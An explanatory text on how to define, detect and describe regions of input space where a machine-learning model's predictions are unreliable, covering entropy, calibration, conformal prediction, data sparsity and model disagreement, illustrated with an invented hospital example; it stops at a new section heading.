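# Describing where a machine-learning model's predictions are unreliable

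## Predictions, uncertainty and regions of input space

A knowledge gap is a set of possible inputs for which a trained model's predictions are unreliable. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the simple example of a clinical decision model trained only on patients aged 5 to 10 and 80 to 90. A doctor who knows this will distrust the model's output for a 40-year-old patient. Most gaps are harder to notice, because models use many features at once and nobody chose which combinations the data would lack. Researchers have therefore tried to find gaps automatically and describe them in a form people can read, such as a logical formula, a decision tree, a few typical examples or an English sentence.

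### Models, errors and uncertainty scores

A trained model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a prediction of an outcome y. Its input space is the set of all inputs it could receive. For tabular data, each feature is one dimension of this space. A model that uses a patient's age, blood pressure and number of earlier hospital stays has a three-dimensional input space, and each possible patient is a point in it. A region is any subset of the input space. Patients over 80 form a region, and so does a scattered set of points that has no short description.

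Developers fit f to training data, which are pairs of inputs and known outcomes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the usual assumption: an unknown probability distribution P generates the pairs, each independently of the others. P fixes how common each kind of input is and how outcomes vary for a given input. Training aims at a function with low risk, meaning low expected loss:

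R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here the loss ℓ measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the outcome is y. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Since nobody knows P, developers estimate the risk by averaging the loss over test examples kept out of training.

A model's average error can hide large differences in how well it predicts different kinds of input. Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, examined three models that predict the formation energy of certain oxides. The three had nearly the same average error, but each did well on a different kind of crystal.

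An error is the loss on a single example, and it can be computed only after someone has observed the true outcome. An uncertainty score u(x) can be computed beforehand from the model and the input alone, and it is meant to be larger where the prediction deserves less trust. The score often doesn't match the error. A prediction may be right despite a high score, and a wrong prediction with a low score is a confident error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, for example, show two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with stated certainties of about 83% and 88%.

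### Entropy

Many classifiers return a probability for each possible label instead of a single label. A common uncertainty score is the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x), summed over the labels y

With two labels, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.47 bits, and complete certainty gives zero. The prediction for every input has an entropy, so entropy can be mapped across input space. *Predictive modeling approaches in laser-based material processing* (2020) contains such maps for three materials, with the input variables as the axes.

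Entropy alone does not show why the probabilities are spread out, and researchers usually distinguish two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, so more training data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a coin flip and epistemic uncertainty with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

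The same contrast appears in medicine. Two patients with identical records may recover differently, and a model that uses only those records cannot tell them apart, however many such records it learns from. For the forty-year-old patient in the opening example, the problem is missing data. But whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. Researchers disagree about how sharp the distinction is, partly because what is reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge, as *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out.

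### Disagreement within an ensemble

One way to estimate the two parts separately is to train several models on the same task, for example from different random starting points, and compare their outputs. Such a collection is an ensemble. Let its M members give the probability distributions p₁, …, p_M for an input x. Hüllermeier and Waegeman present the following split, which they trace to Depeweg and colleagues (2018):

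total entropy = H(average of p₁, …, p_M)

expected entropy = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M)

mutual information = total entropy − expected entropy

Expected entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, the average spread within each ensemble member's own prediction. Mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty, which is how much one would learn about which model is right by seeing the true outcome. It grows when the members disagree.

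| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Patient B | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average prediction is the same for both patients, so total entropy cannot distinguish them. The members all give even odds for patient A, whereas for patient B they predict opposite outcomes, each with fairly high confidence. More data on patients like B would probably help. However, if all the members make the same mistake with the same confidence, mutual information is zero and does not reveal the mistake.

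### Calibration

Calibration concerns whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it for a predicted label Ŷ with confidence P̂:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. To check calibration, analysts sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and a calibrated model's plot follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while the other 40 have confidence 0.6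 and 24 are right. The accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were poorly calibrated and typically too confident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), however, reports that some later families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated. To improve calibration, Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single extra parameter. *VOLTA* (2026) still describes the method as simple and effective.

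A perfectly calibrated model can still have a knowledge gap. Suppose that 50 of the 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 concern patients under 60, with 47 correct, and the other 50 concern older patients, with 33 correct. Overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the confidence, but accuracy is 94% for the younger patients and 66% for the older ones. Binning by confidence alone averages over this difference.

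### Prediction sets

In conformal prediction, the model returns a set of labels, or an interval for a numerical outcome, built to contain the true outcome with a probability that the user chooses. The probability that the set or interval contains the true outcome is called its coverage. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the technique assumes nothing about the model and very little about the distribution of the data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the standard procedure, which needs a calibration set of labelled examples, say 500, that were not used in training.

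1. Compute a score for each calibration example, larger when the model did worse. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
2. Choose an error rate α and find a threshold q̂, roughly the score that a share 1 − α of the calibration examples do not exceed. With n examples, q̂ is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input, form the set of all labels whose score would be at most q̂.

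In a toy case, nine calibration examples have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85. For α = 0.2 the rule gives the eighth smallest score, so q̂ = 0.60, and the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.40. A patient whose three diagnoses have probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 gets a set of one diagnosis, while a patient with 0.46, 0.42 and 0.12 gets a set of two.

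When calibration and test examples come independently from the same distribution, coverage is at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that this holds however bad the model is. A bad model produces large sets, and if its scores are random noise, the sets are still valid but too large to be useful. Set size is therefore an uncertainty score. *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) averages it over groups of records to find where a model does unusually well or badly. The coverage guarantee is an average over all inputs, so coverage may fall below 1 − α within a particular region.

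### Flagging, explaining and describing

An uncertainty score can support three different tasks, and a method that does one of them well may be no use for the others.

Flagging means deciding whether to trust the prediction for one input. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys systems that do this. The simplest approach is to give the prediction when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstain. Each decision covers only one input, so a user who learns that the model abstained on one patient doesn't learn whether it will abstain on the next.

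Explaining means giving a reason why one input is uncertain. An early method, from *Interpretable Active Learning* (2017), fits a simple model to the certainty scores of points near the input and identifies the features that affect certainty there. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest realistic change to the input that would make the model certain. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, that change might be redrawing its lower part. Each of these explanations applies only to its own input, so even with many of them, the reader must still work out where the uncertain cases begin and end. Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, criticise earlier work on explaining uncertainty for stopping at explanations of single inputs.

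A description of a region is one statement that covers many inputs, including inputs nobody has seen yet. An example is "The model is unreliable for patients over 75 with no previous hospital stay." People can check this statement against data and apply it before running the model.

Developers need descriptions of unreliable regions when they decide what data to collect. Antorán and colleagues give the example of a lender's model that predicts defaults. If the developer can see that certain age or gender groups are sparse in the training data, collecting more records from those groups could make predictions accurate for a wider range of clients. With only a list of applicants whose predictions are uncertain, the developer would not know which groups to collect more records from.

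Users need descriptions of these regions to decide when to rely on a model. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a choice that a person makes on every case, and proposes teaching people the relevant regions before they start work. Users often struggle to discover the regions unaided. In an earlier study by the same group, participants had to describe for themselves where an artificial model was much better or worse than people. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better at the task than the others.

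Scientists have a slightly different reason to want such a description, because they can often choose their inputs. Sutton and colleagues point out that, given a simple description of where the model is accurate, someone screening candidate materials can generate new candidates inside that region instead of taking them at random. In laser processing, a similar description can help choose settings for production, where predictions are confident, or for the next experiment, where they are uncertain. Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023), in *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, add that the decision to use the model in a given region should depend on the accuracy the task requires.

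### Choosing a region and expressing it

Describing a knowledge gap first requires choosing the region, which means deciding what counts as unreliable and how much unreliability is too much. The region must then be expressed in a description language, the set of expressions allowed for naming it. The language might allow at most two conditions joined by "and", such as "age over 75 and no earlier hospital stay", or it might allow any English sentence.

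The named region and the intended one rarely match exactly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 past patients have uncertainty scores above some threshold, and that the rule just quoted covers 120 patients, 80 of them among the 100. The rule's support, the share of the data it covers, is 12%. It misses 20 uncertain patients and includes 40 whose scores were low. The fidelity of the description is how closely the two regions match. Adding conditions and exceptions would raise fidelity, but fewer people could remember or use the rule.

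Methods differ in whether they first choose a region or the form of its description. Mozannar and colleagues represent images or texts as points in a space where similar items lie close together, pick out a neighbourhood of points, and then have a large language model describe it from examples inside and outside. The neighbourhood may fit the data well but be hard to describe briefly. Sutton and colleagues search only among conjunctions of simple conditions, so every region they consider has a readable description, but they can only approximate unreliable regions of other shapes.

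A description can also use features other than the model's inputs. The three materials models studied by Sutton and colleagues represent each crystal with 472 to 1,400 numbers, few of which mean anything to a chemist. The researchers based their descriptions on a separate, short list of features, such as the angles of the crystal's repeating unit and the percentage of aluminium among its metal atoms.

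## What makes a prediction unreliable: five competing definitions

Researchers have defined a knowledge gap as a region where the model often errs, where its estimated uncertainty is high, where its uncertainty is epistemic, where it had little training data, or where equally good models make conflicting predictions. These regions often overlap, so researchers can adopt one definition without defending it, but the regions can also differ greatly.

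### An invented hospital

In this invented example, a hospital uses a model to predict whether a patient will return within a month of discharge. Its analysts group patients by age and by whether they had a certain blood test, then check the predictions for 1,000 validation patients whose records were not used in training. The stated error is the error rate implied by the model's own probabilities, so a prediction made with probability 0.95 has a stated error of 5%. Disagreement means differences between the predictions of an ensemble's members.

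| Group (invented figures) | Validation patients | Observed error | Stated error | Disagreement | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–74, test done | 600 | 5% | 5% | low | 6,000 |
| Ages 75+, test done | 200 | 25% | 25% | low | 2,000 |
| Ages 18–74, no test | 150 | 12% | 30% | high | 40 |
| Ages 75+, no test | 50 | 40% | 6% | low | 1,500, outdated |
| Under 18 | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 0 |

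The outdated records are from before the hospital changed how it treats untested older patients. Over all 1,000 patients, the model makes 118 errors, while its probabilities imply 128, so on average it looks slightly too cautious. Each definition needs a cut-off. Here, a rate above 20% counts as high for either kind of error, and fewer than 100 training records counts as too few.

### High observed error

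The most direct definition uses the model's mistakes. A region G is a gap if the probability of a wrong prediction inside it exceeds a limit t:

P(f(X) ≠ Y | X in G) > t

Analysts estimate this probability as the share of labelled examples in G that the model predicts wrongly. In the hospital, patients over 75 form the gap, with or without the test.

This definition covers every cause of error, including noise, bad labels, outdated records and a model that is too simple. But it requires known outcomes, so it can't be applied to children. It also applies to groups rather than single inputs, and the choice of groups affects the result. If the analysts had split patients only by whether they had the test, the untested group would have had 38 errors among 200 patients, or 19%, just under the limit. They would have missed the 40% error rate among older untested patients.

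### High stated uncertainty

An uncertainty score needs no outcomes, so a gap can also be the set of inputs with high scores:

G = {x : u(x) ≥ τ}

In 1970 C. K. Chow showed how to derive the threshold τ from costs. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the most likely label has probability p, predicting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, which gives Chow's rejection rule:

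abstain on x if the highest p(y|x) is below 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the hospital's model would abstain on tested patients over 75, whose stated error is 25%, and on untested younger patients, whose stated error is 30%.

Chow's rule minimises expected loss if the probabilities are the true ones, but a model has only its own estimates. This example assumes that every patient in a group has the group's average rates. With the model's estimates, the rule abstains on 350 patients, for a loss of 70, and errors among the other 650 add 50, for a total of 120. Never abstaining would give a total of 118. With the true error rates, the rule would instead abstain on everyone over 75, for a total of 98. Using the model's estimates is slightly worse than never abstaining here because the model is too cautious about one group and far too confident about another.

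### Confident errors

The model is overconfident about the 50 untested patients over 75. Its probabilities imply three errors among them, but it makes 20. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the model's stated error rate for these patients, 6%, is almost the same as for the group it predicts best. Any threshold low enough to flag them would therefore flag nearly everyone.

Individual confident errors are normal, because even a calibrated model is wrong one time in 20 when it is 95% confident. The 30 errors among tested younger patients match the number expected from the model's probabilities. A region is suspect when confident errors are much more frequent there than those probabilities imply. Some researchers search for such regions by partitioning the data.

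*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* offers a geometric reason for this kind of overconfidence. The last layer of a typical neural classifier computes a linear score for each label from features the network has learned, then converts the scores to probabilities. At a decision boundary, the two highest scores are equal. The difference between them grows as a point moves away from the boundary, whether or not there were training data in that direction. For n labels, and a point at distance δ or more from the nearest boundary,

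highest probability ≥ e^(ρδ) / (e^(ρδ) + n − 1)

where ρ is the smallest distance between the weight vectors of any two labels. The paper gives figures for an image classifier with ten labels, for which ρ is 0.876. Every point at least 5.07 units from a boundary must receive a probability of 90% or more. The feature space is about 110 units across, whereas the region spanned by the training images is about 10 units across. High confidence therefore extends far beyond the data, although the bound leaves open how many real images would land out there.

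### High epistemic uncertainty

Stated uncertainty mixes randomness with ignorance. A stricter definition keeps only the ignorance:

G = {x : epistemic uncertainty of x ≥ τ}

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call the part of input space where this quantity is high a "state of ignorance". They propose withholding explanations of predictions there, arguing that an explanation describes the model, and the model represents the population well only where it had data.

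Mutual information within an ensemble is one measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) uses a simpler one, the variance of the members' probabilities for a label. Like mutual information, this variance is zero when all the members give the same probabilities, even if the outcome is highly uncertain.

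By this definition, the only group whose predictions count as unreliable is younger patients without the test. Tested patients over 75 are excluded because the ensemble members agree that their outcomes are hard to predict. The definition also misses untested patients over 75, because all the members learned the same obsolete pattern from the same 1,500 records and therefore make the same errors.

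The estimate of epistemic uncertainty depends heavily on the kind of model. On a wine-quality dataset, Mikriukov and colleagues report a mean variance of 0.083 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.0004 for a logistic regression, which can only combine the features in a fixed linear form. The logistic regression was about 200 times less uncertain by this measure but also less accurate, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.73 against 0.81. The researchers also built the two ensembles differently, which may explain part of the difference in variance. Still, a rigid model gives nearly the same answer each time someone refits it, so low variance can result from a model's rigidity as well as from its knowledge.

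*Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) describes robustness quantification, which measures how much epistemic uncertainty a model could tolerate before its prediction changed, instead of estimating how much there is. In an earlier comparison by the same researchers, this method identified unreliable predictions better than uncertainty scores did, at least on artificial data, and when the data were scarce or their distribution had shifted.

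### Too little nearby training data

Another approach ignores the model and looks only at its training data. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and choose a radius ρ and a minimum number of records k. A point q lies in a sparse region if fewer than k training records are within distance ρ of it:

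G = {q : number of records t with distance(t, q) ≤ ρ is below k}

They call a point outside this region "covered", which is unrelated to the coverage of prediction sets. Suppose age is the only feature, left in years for simplicity, the training patients are aged 20, 24, 25, 31, 60 and 62, k is 2, and ρ is 5 years. A 28-year-old has three records within five years, so is covered. A 35-year-old has only one, the patient aged 31, so is not covered.

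With two features, one could draw a circle of radius ρ around every record and mark each place that lies inside fewer than k circles. The circles cut the plane into a number of pieces that grows with the square of the number of records, so this becomes slow. Asudeh and colleagues use a Voronoi diagram of order k instead, which divides the plane into cells so that all points in a cell have the same k nearest records. Their procedure has three steps:

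1. Build the diagram.
2. In each cell, find the area within distance ρ of all k of the cell's records.
3. Mark the rest of the cell as sparse.

This works because a point has at least k records within distance ρ exactly when its k nearest records are all within ρ. For n records, the procedure takes time proportional to at most k²n log n, and checking a new point afterwards takes about k + log n steps. The exact method is impractical with many features, so the researchers approximate the region from random sample points. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but far fewer were enough in their experiments.

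In the hospital, the gap now consists of untested younger patients and everyone under 18. This is the only definition so far that classifies children. The untested patients over 75 fall outside the gap because they have plenty of records, and the definition counts records regardless of when the hospital collected them.

Asudeh and colleagues treat sparsity as a warning to be considered alongside other evidence. A region far from the decision boundary may need few records, because more of them would not change the prediction. A densely populated region may still be unreliable for other reasons, such as poor labels for a minority group. The sparse regions also have irregular shapes bounded by arcs, so someone would still have to describe them in words.

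*Ignorance-Aware Approaches and Algorithms for Prototype Selection in Machine Learning* (2019) compares such empty spaces in a dataset to the voids, or ignorance zones, that mapmakers find in spatial data. A simple measure of a gap's size is the radius of the largest ball in it that contains no training points. In one dimension the ball is an interval. For the clinical model trained on patients aged 5 to 10 and 80 to 90, the interval between the two groups runs from 10 to 80, so its centre is 45 and its radius is 35 years. The radius makes gaps easy to compare, but it understates the size of long, thin ones and changes if someone rescales a feature.

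### Warnings that combine sparsity and mixed outcomes

A fixed count treats two nearly identical inputs differently if they fall on either side of the cut-off. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2024), in *Reliability evaluation of individual predictions*, replace it with probabilities. Pₒ is the probability that an input is an outlier relative to the training data, and Pᵤ is the probability that it lies in a region where outcomes vary a great deal. They combine the two into a strong and a weak warning:

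strongRU = Pₒ × Pᵤ

weakRU = Pₒ + Pᵤ − Pₒ × Pᵤ

The strong warning is high only if both problems are present, the weak one if either is.

To find Pₒ, they compare the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training record with the same distance for every training record. In their example, the input is at least as isolated as 90% of the records. An expert has estimated that 20% of the records are outliers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which puts the estimated boundary at 80%. The input is one standard deviation beyond that boundary, so the normal distribution gives Pₒ = 0.84. For a prediction with two possible labels, Pᵤ is the entropy of the labels among the k nearest records. If seven of ten neighbours had one label and three had the other, Pᵤ would be 0.88, strongRU would be about 0.74 and weakRU about 0.98.

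Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the problems are independent. This assumption is questionable for isolated inputs, whose nearest neighbours may be so far away that their labels carry little information about the input. The researchers nonetheless report that high values consistently accompanied poor predictions across a range of datasets and models. They also found that prediction intervals and conformal prediction missed outliers that their own measures detected.

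In *Finding Meaningful Gaps to Guide Data Acquisition for a Radiation Adjudication System*, Gisolfi, Fiterau and Dubrawski (2015) looked for gaps in the data for a system that screens vehicles at borders. Real threats are rare, so the training data contained simulated ones. The researchers searched two- and three-dimensional views of the data for places where training and test data differed, and for places where the classifier did badly. One mismatch came from a parameter that had changed between two rounds of simulation. To test whether filling a gap helps, they cut a hole in the training data, which left accuracy at 75.0%. Accuracy rose to 75.7% after they found and filled the hole, compared with 75.2% for a model trained on a random subset of the original data. This favours targeted collection, but only by half a percentage point in one reported comparison.

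### Disagreement among equally good models

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, collect models whose validation errors differ by at most ε and define the region where they conflict:

G = {x : two models in the collection give different labels to x}

On the datasets tested, models whose performance differed by less than 5% disagreed on between 10.64% and 28.81% of validation examples. This can happen because models with equal error rates can be wrong on different examples. If two models for a yes-or-no question are each wrong on 10% of cases, and never on the same ones, they disagree on 20%. Wherever two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and the prediction depends on which model is used.

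Learning theory has an older, stricter form of the idea. Let H be the set of models that a learning method may choose from. The version space is the set of models in H that label every training example correctly, and its disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two of these models differ. Suppose H consists of rules of the form "high risk from age θ upwards", and the training data are two low-risk patients, aged 30 and 48, and two high-risk patients, aged 61 and 80. Any θ above 48 and up to 61 fits the data, so the rules in the version space disagree only about patients aged between 48 and 61.

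*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) bases a method for selective classification, meaning classification with the option to abstain, on this region. The method predicts where the whole version space agrees and abstains elsewhere. If the true rule belongs to H and the labels contain no noise, the true rule is in the version space. Unanimous predictions must then match it, so the method never makes an error when it predicts.

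The guarantee depends on both conditions. If the data are noisy, there may be no model in H that fits every example, which is one reason to allow models that are almost as good as the best. The choice of H matters too. In the age example, every rule that fits assigns low risk to a ten-year-old, although the data include no children. If H also allowed rules with a second high-risk group among the very young, the ten-year-old would fall in the disagreement region.

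If the hospital's ensemble members have similar validation errors, they also form a collection of the kind Renard and colleagues study. They disagree on the untested younger patients, whom the epistemic definition also picked out. The two definitions can differ on children, because an ensemble is a small sample of models, often all of one type, and its members may extend the adult pattern to children in the same way. A search over all the models that fit equally well would find some that make different predictions for children.

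### The same patients under each definition

| Group (invented figures) | Observed error | Stated uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Sparse data | Equally good models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–74, test done | no | no | no | no | no |
| Ages 75+, test done | gap | gap | no | no | no |
| Ages 18–74, no test | no | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| Ages 75+, no test | gap | no | no | no | no |
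| Under 18 | unknown | unknown | unknown | gap | depends on the models allowed |

Predictions for the untested younger patients count as unreliable under four of the five definitions, though their error rate of 12% is almost exactly the hospital's average. Predictions for the untested patients over 75, which have by far the highest error rate, count as unreliable under only one. A majority vote among the definitions would therefore miss the patients most at risk from the model, because the signals that agree are not independent. A shortage of records tends to raise ensemble disagreement, stated uncertainty and the number of models that fit all at once, while outdated records affect none of the three.

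The other definitions still have uses. More records might well bring the error among untested younger patients below 12%, but the observed error alone does not indicate where new data would help.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists and materials scientists usually define where a model is reliable rather than where it is unreliable. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) defines a model's applicability domain as the region where its predictions can be expected to be accurate and reliable. The paper covers models that predict vaccine yield from sensor readings, where production conditions can drift away from those in the historical data.

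An applicability measure assigns each input a number that should rise as expected accuracy falls, and inputs below a threshold belong to the domain. Khurshid and colleagues divide the measures into two families. Novelty measures use only the inputs, for example the average distance to the five nearest training points. Another is leverage, which measures how far an input x lies from the centre of the training data, whose features form the matrix X:

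h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Confidence measures also use the model, for example the spread of predictions within an ensemble. Khurshid and colleagues consider this family the more powerful. They tested eight techniques on five datasets, and the best was one they had introduced, a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights. They stress that even a good measure tracks accuracy only on average, so some predictions with low estimated uncertainty will have large errors.

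The field therefore has the same range of definitions, and Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* that none is uniquely correct. They tried four definitions. An input was in the domain if (1) its material was chemically similar to the training materials, (2) the model's error on it was small, (3) the model's error on a group of similar inputs was small, or (4) the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate for such a group. They included groups because a single prediction far outside the domain can be right by luck.

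Schultz and colleagues then asked whether one measure could predict all four. They used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps together, so the total is high where data are plentiful. Inputs with low density were generally chemically unlike the training data and had large errors and inaccurate uncertainty estimates. The approach worked for most of the datasets and models they examined. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training points, can include regions with no data, such as the empty middle when the points lie on a circle. Kernel density estimation avoids this flaw. Sutton and colleagues instead look for domains of applicability that they can state as logical conditions.

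### Sorting flagged inputs by cause

*What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) takes the inputs that an uncertainty score has flagged and sorts them by cause, instead of choosing one definition. The method, first called DAUX and later DAUC, compares inputs by the features the network has learned, using a similarity function that is large for inputs close together.

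An input is an outlier if its average similarity to the training examples is lower than that of the most isolated training example. For the other flagged inputs, the method uses labelled validation examples. Let ĉ be the label predicted for x, and let P(c → c′) be the average similarity between x and the validation examples with true label c that the model labelled c′. There are two scores:

boundary score = Σ P(c → c), summed over all labels c other than ĉ

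misclassification score = Σ P(c → ĉ), summed over all labels c other than ĉ

The boundary score is high if x resembles examples that the model correctly gave some other label, which suggests that x lies between classes. The misclassification score is high if x resembles examples that the model wrongly gave the label it now gives x. An input can exceed the thresholds for both scores or for neither.

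The causes need different remedies. Outliers need new labelled data from their part of input space. Fine-tuning the existing model may help with boundary cases, while misclassified regions away from a boundary may need different features or a different training set. Sun and colleagues also found that different uncertainty scores tend to flag different kinds of input, so switching scores can change the kind of gap an analyst finds.

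In the hospital, this method would probably not class untested younger patients as outliers, because the training data include 40 such patients and a new one would be no more isolated than the most isolated training record. It would never sort the untested patients over 75, because the uncertainty score does not flag them. Applying the misclassification score to everyone might not solve this, because that score reflects the number of misclassified examples nearby, not their share of nearby examples. Tested younger patients account for more errors than untested older patients (30 versus 20), even though their error rate is much lower (5% versus 40%).

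### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated

Defining a gap by epistemic uncertainty requires a way to separate ignorance from randomness, and several researchers have argued that the standard measures do this badly. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model has no information about it, so it gives equal weight to every probability p between 0 and 1. The average p is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The average entropy over all values of p is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, and this part is usually read as aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining 0.28 bits are mutual information, which is usually read as epistemic uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty is therefore classed as aleatoric, even though the model has no information about how random the outcome is. A model that gives half its weight to p = 0 and half to p = 1 gets the full 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, although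 it has ruled out every value in between.

Wimmer and colleagues raised objections of this kind in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2023). Kirchhof and colleagues argued more broadly in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025) that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other. In the example above, for instance, the first model has more epistemic uncertainty if the term means how many possibilities remain open, but the second has more if it means how sharply the remaining possibilities conflict. Bickford Smith and colleagues concluded in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers want to discuss.

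The case for keeping the distinction is mainly practical. Zhu and colleagues point out that high epistemic uncertainty calls for more labelled data, while high aleatoric uncertainty calls for extra features or a more flexible class of models. Across four tabular datasets and five kinds of model, Mikriukov and colleagues found that explanations of predictions were much less stable where estimated epistemic uncertainty was high. Bickford Smith and colleagues themselves accept that the standard measures can be useful in deciding which data to collect.

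These findings support using the estimates in practice, but they do not establish that the estimates isolate ignorance, since a score can be useful for choosing data while still mixing ignorance with aleatoric uncertainty. The distinction between the two is easier to defend if one fixes the features, the class of models and the source of the data, and then asks how much the predictions would improve with unlimited records of the same kind. The remedies Zhu and colleagues list for aleatoric uncertainty address a different question, because they change the features or the class of models.

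### Whether noise is a gap in knowledge

The model is wrong about a quarter of the tested patients over 75, and its predicted probabilities reflect that error rate. Suppose their return to hospital depends largely on whether someone can care for them at home, which the records omit. Another 10,000 such records would then leave the error at 25%.

For a developer deciding which records to collect, this noise is not a gap in the model's knowledge, because the model already gives the best answer its inputs allow. But a doctor who relies on these predictions will be wrong one time in four, and needs a warning whatever the cause. The hospital may also have a gap in its own knowledge, which it could close by recording who has care at home.

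For the developer's purpose, the natural quantity is the excess error, meaning the model's error minus the lowest error that any model could achieve with the same features:

excess(x) = P(f(x) ≠ Y | x) − min over y of P(Y ≠ y | x)

The excess could be zero for the tested patients over 75 and is probably large for the untested ones, though some of their 40% may also be noise. The second term is hard to determine because it depends on the true distribution of outcomes, which nobody knows. Analysts can estimate it directly only where the same input recurs often enough to show how its outcomes vary, and with many features, hardly any two patients have identical records.

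## What data can establish about a region

Few patients have identical records, so analysts usually have at most one outcome for estimating the model's error rate on an exact input. They therefore measure errors over a group of patients and draw conclusions about the region that group came from. How much they can conclude depends on how they formed the region and how many others they could have picked.

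### Level sets and averages

Let η(x) be the true probability that the model is wrong on input x. A level set collects inputs one by one, according to their own error rates:

L = {x : η(x) ≥ τ}

The definition of a gap by observed error is looser. It admits any set G whose inputs have a high error rate on average:

average of η(x) over G ≥ τ

Every part of L satisfies the second condition, but a set that satisfies it can also contain many inputs outside L. Suppose G holds 100 patients, 60 with an error probability of 45% and 40 with an error probability of 7.5%, so that the average is 30%. A doctor who distrusts the model throughout G will discard 40 predictions that each have a 92.5% chance of being right. Averages can also hide a gap. In the hospital example, the error rate is 19% among untested patients of all ages but 40% among those over 75. Averages of uncertainty, such as the average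 set sizes that Du and colleagues use, can mislead in the same ways.

Searching for the largest region with a high average error rate makes the first problem worse, because the search can enlarge the region by adding inputs on which the model is reliable. If it added 66 tested younger patients, whose error rate is 5%, to the 50 untested patients over 75, the average would still be just above the 20% limit.

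The level set of an uncertainty score is easy to compute. A doctor would prefer the level set of η, but nobody knows η.

### Why no method can vouch for every single input

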